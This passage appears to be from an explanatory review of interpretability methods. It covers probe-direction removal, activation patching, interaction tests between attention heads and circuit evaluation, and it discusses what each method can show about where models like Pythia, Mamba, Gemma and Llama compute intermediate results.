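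Removing the direction a probe reads can leave the variable in the stream. Suppose the stream holds two numbers, both equal to the variable $y$, so $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first. Removing the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can read $y$ perfectly. The model then fails if later layers use the first number, even though $y is still there, and succeeds if they use the second, which makes $y$ look unnecessary. Neither result shows whether the model needs $y$.

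The most readable layer was also not the most fragile one. The table gives results on the bracket task for three pretrained models that the study fine-tuned on it.

| Model | Number of layers | Most readable layer | Layer with largest loss | Loss there (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 11 | 7 | 30.2 |
| Mamba-130M | 24 | 23 | 19 | 46.3 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 22 | 9 | 21.2 |

At Mamba's layer 23, a probe was 99.0% accurate, but removing its direction reduced the model's performance by only 0.7 points. The exact depth at which the model is most fragile is uncertain, because the losses varied across the four training runs with standard deviations of 19 to 23 points. Still, if the model computes a variable early and the residual stream carries it forward, one would expect readability to peak late. The layer where a probe is most accurate may then come well after the layer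 where the model computes the variable.

A stricter test removes one direction after another so that no linear probe can read the variable. On the odd-or-even task, this reduced above-chance accuracy by 71% in Pythia-160M and 89% in Mamba-130M. Removing equally many random directions reduced it by less than 3%. When only a single direction was removed, neither model had appeared to depend much on what the probe read. The larger removal was often incomplete, since probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases in the pretrained models.

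Patching Mamba's stream at layer 22 recovered 97.5% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs on the odd-or-even task, although removing any single probe direction there barely affected performance. *Refit the Probe* concludes that even its stricter test shows only that the model can't do the task without the removed directions, not where the computation happens.

Refitting probes would also be useful in layer ablation studies. After removing Llama's layer 15, researchers could train a new probe at each later layer to read the result of a division. If the probes could still read the result but the model's answer was wrong, the model could work out the result without layer 15.

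### Evidence that can support a location

The best reply to these objections is that the argument can rest on several tests together. If ablation, patching and restoration all identify the same layer, and the layer's proposed role predicts what the model does on new inputs, coincidence is a poor explanation. Predicting a particular wrong answer, such as 51 instead of 110, is especially strong evidence because general damage rarely produces that exact error.

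*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) describes a strict test of this kind for chains of lookups. Researchers change one fact, record the model's activations as it writes the affected step, and insert those activations into a run with the original fact. This patch succeeds only if the final answer is the one the changed fact implies. As a control, they insert the same activations at a random position.

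*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* combines several tests on logic problems of one or two steps. A typical prompt gives the truth values of A and B, defines C in terms of them and asks for C. Mean ablation showed that the model needed the facts mainly in early layers, the definition in middle layers and the question in late ones. This order stayed the same when the definition came before the facts in the prompt. In patching experiments, the influence of a changed fact moved towards the last token through successive layers. The comparison with random heads described earlier adds evidence that Qwen3 needs particular heads for these problems.

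This is good evidence for a sequence of stages that recurs across problems. The study includes only problems that the model solved in both the original and the altered version, so it doesn't explain failures. The paper also states that its MLP experiments show when the MLPs matter, but not what they compute. The experiments therefore don't precisely locate the step that turns the values of A and B into a value for C.

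A further worry is that a component's effect may change when other components do, which matters for reasoning in which later steps use earlier results. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one component at a time generally can't detect this. They therefore change two together. If $y(a, b)$ is the logit difference with outputs $a$ and $b$ from an earlier and a later head, the change in the later head's effect is

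$$\bigl[y(a_1, b_1) - y(a_1, b_0)\bigr] - \bigl[y(a_0, b_1) - y(a_0, b_0)\bigr],$$

where 0 marks the normal output and 1 a replacement. For two heads in GPT-2 small's well-studied circuit for choosing the right name in a sentence, this was only 2.62% of the effect's typical size in the median run. A repeat on 24 new prompts stayed within limits that the researchers had set in advance. They call the result exploratory, but it supports the practice of combining separate measurements, at least for this circuit.

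The same circuit is worse at predicting the model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines 137 of the model's wrong answers that an expanded circuit reproduced. Adding one signal from the expanded circuit to the original circuit reproduced 120 of them. A circuit found from correct answers may therefore leave out something the model regularly uses.

*Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) is the most careful recent test of a two-step process. The model reads a rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", then eight examples and a new number. It must check the condition, then choose the word. Thavarasa and Sukumar copied the last token's vector from three kinds of donor prompt into a run where the condition was true and the answer was "dog". The table shows what the patched model should answer if the vector carries the condition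 and what it should answer if the vector carries the word.

| Donor's rule | Donor's condition | Donor's answer | If the vector carries the condition | If the vector carries the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | False | cat | cat | cat |
| Words swapped | True | cat | dog | cat |
| Words swapped | False | dog | cat | dog |

Patching from the two swapped donors distinguishes the possibilities. In Gemma-3-4B, the result followed the condition in at least 97% of cases when patching at layers 20 to 22, but followed the word from layer 23 onward. The first pattern met criteria fixed in advance in 17 of 18 combinations of three models and six languages, and narrowly missed them in the other. Patching along a learned "truth" direction recovered 67% of the effect, compared with 3% for a random direction of equal length.

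Thavarasa and Sukumar also used new inputs to test a small set of directions that seemed to control the choice of word. They found that the directions encoded the particular words "dog" and "cat" rather than a general step of choosing. Swapping the directions switched those two words almost perfectly, but the effect was close to zero in every model when they tried the same directions on a different pair of words.

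Even the strong result at layers 20 to 22 doesn't show where the model checks the condition. Patches at the number's own token had the most influence at layers 14 and 15 and none by layer 20. Thavarasa and Sukumar conclude that the model checks the condition at the number's token and later moves the result to the last token, much like the imagined model that copies 110. But a patch at the number's token might transfer the number itself rather than the result of the check. Patching from a donor prompt with the same number but a different threshold would distinguish these possibilities. If the patched answer matched the donor's answer, the model must already have made the comparison by that layer.

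Researchers could test Llama's layer 15 with a similar donor, by taking the layer's output from "20 − 8 =" and inserting it into "20 / 8 =". If the answer stayed at 2.5, the layer probably supplied the numbers and later layers did the calculation. An answer of 12 would be harder to interpret, because the layer might have done the subtraction or only passed on the minus sign.
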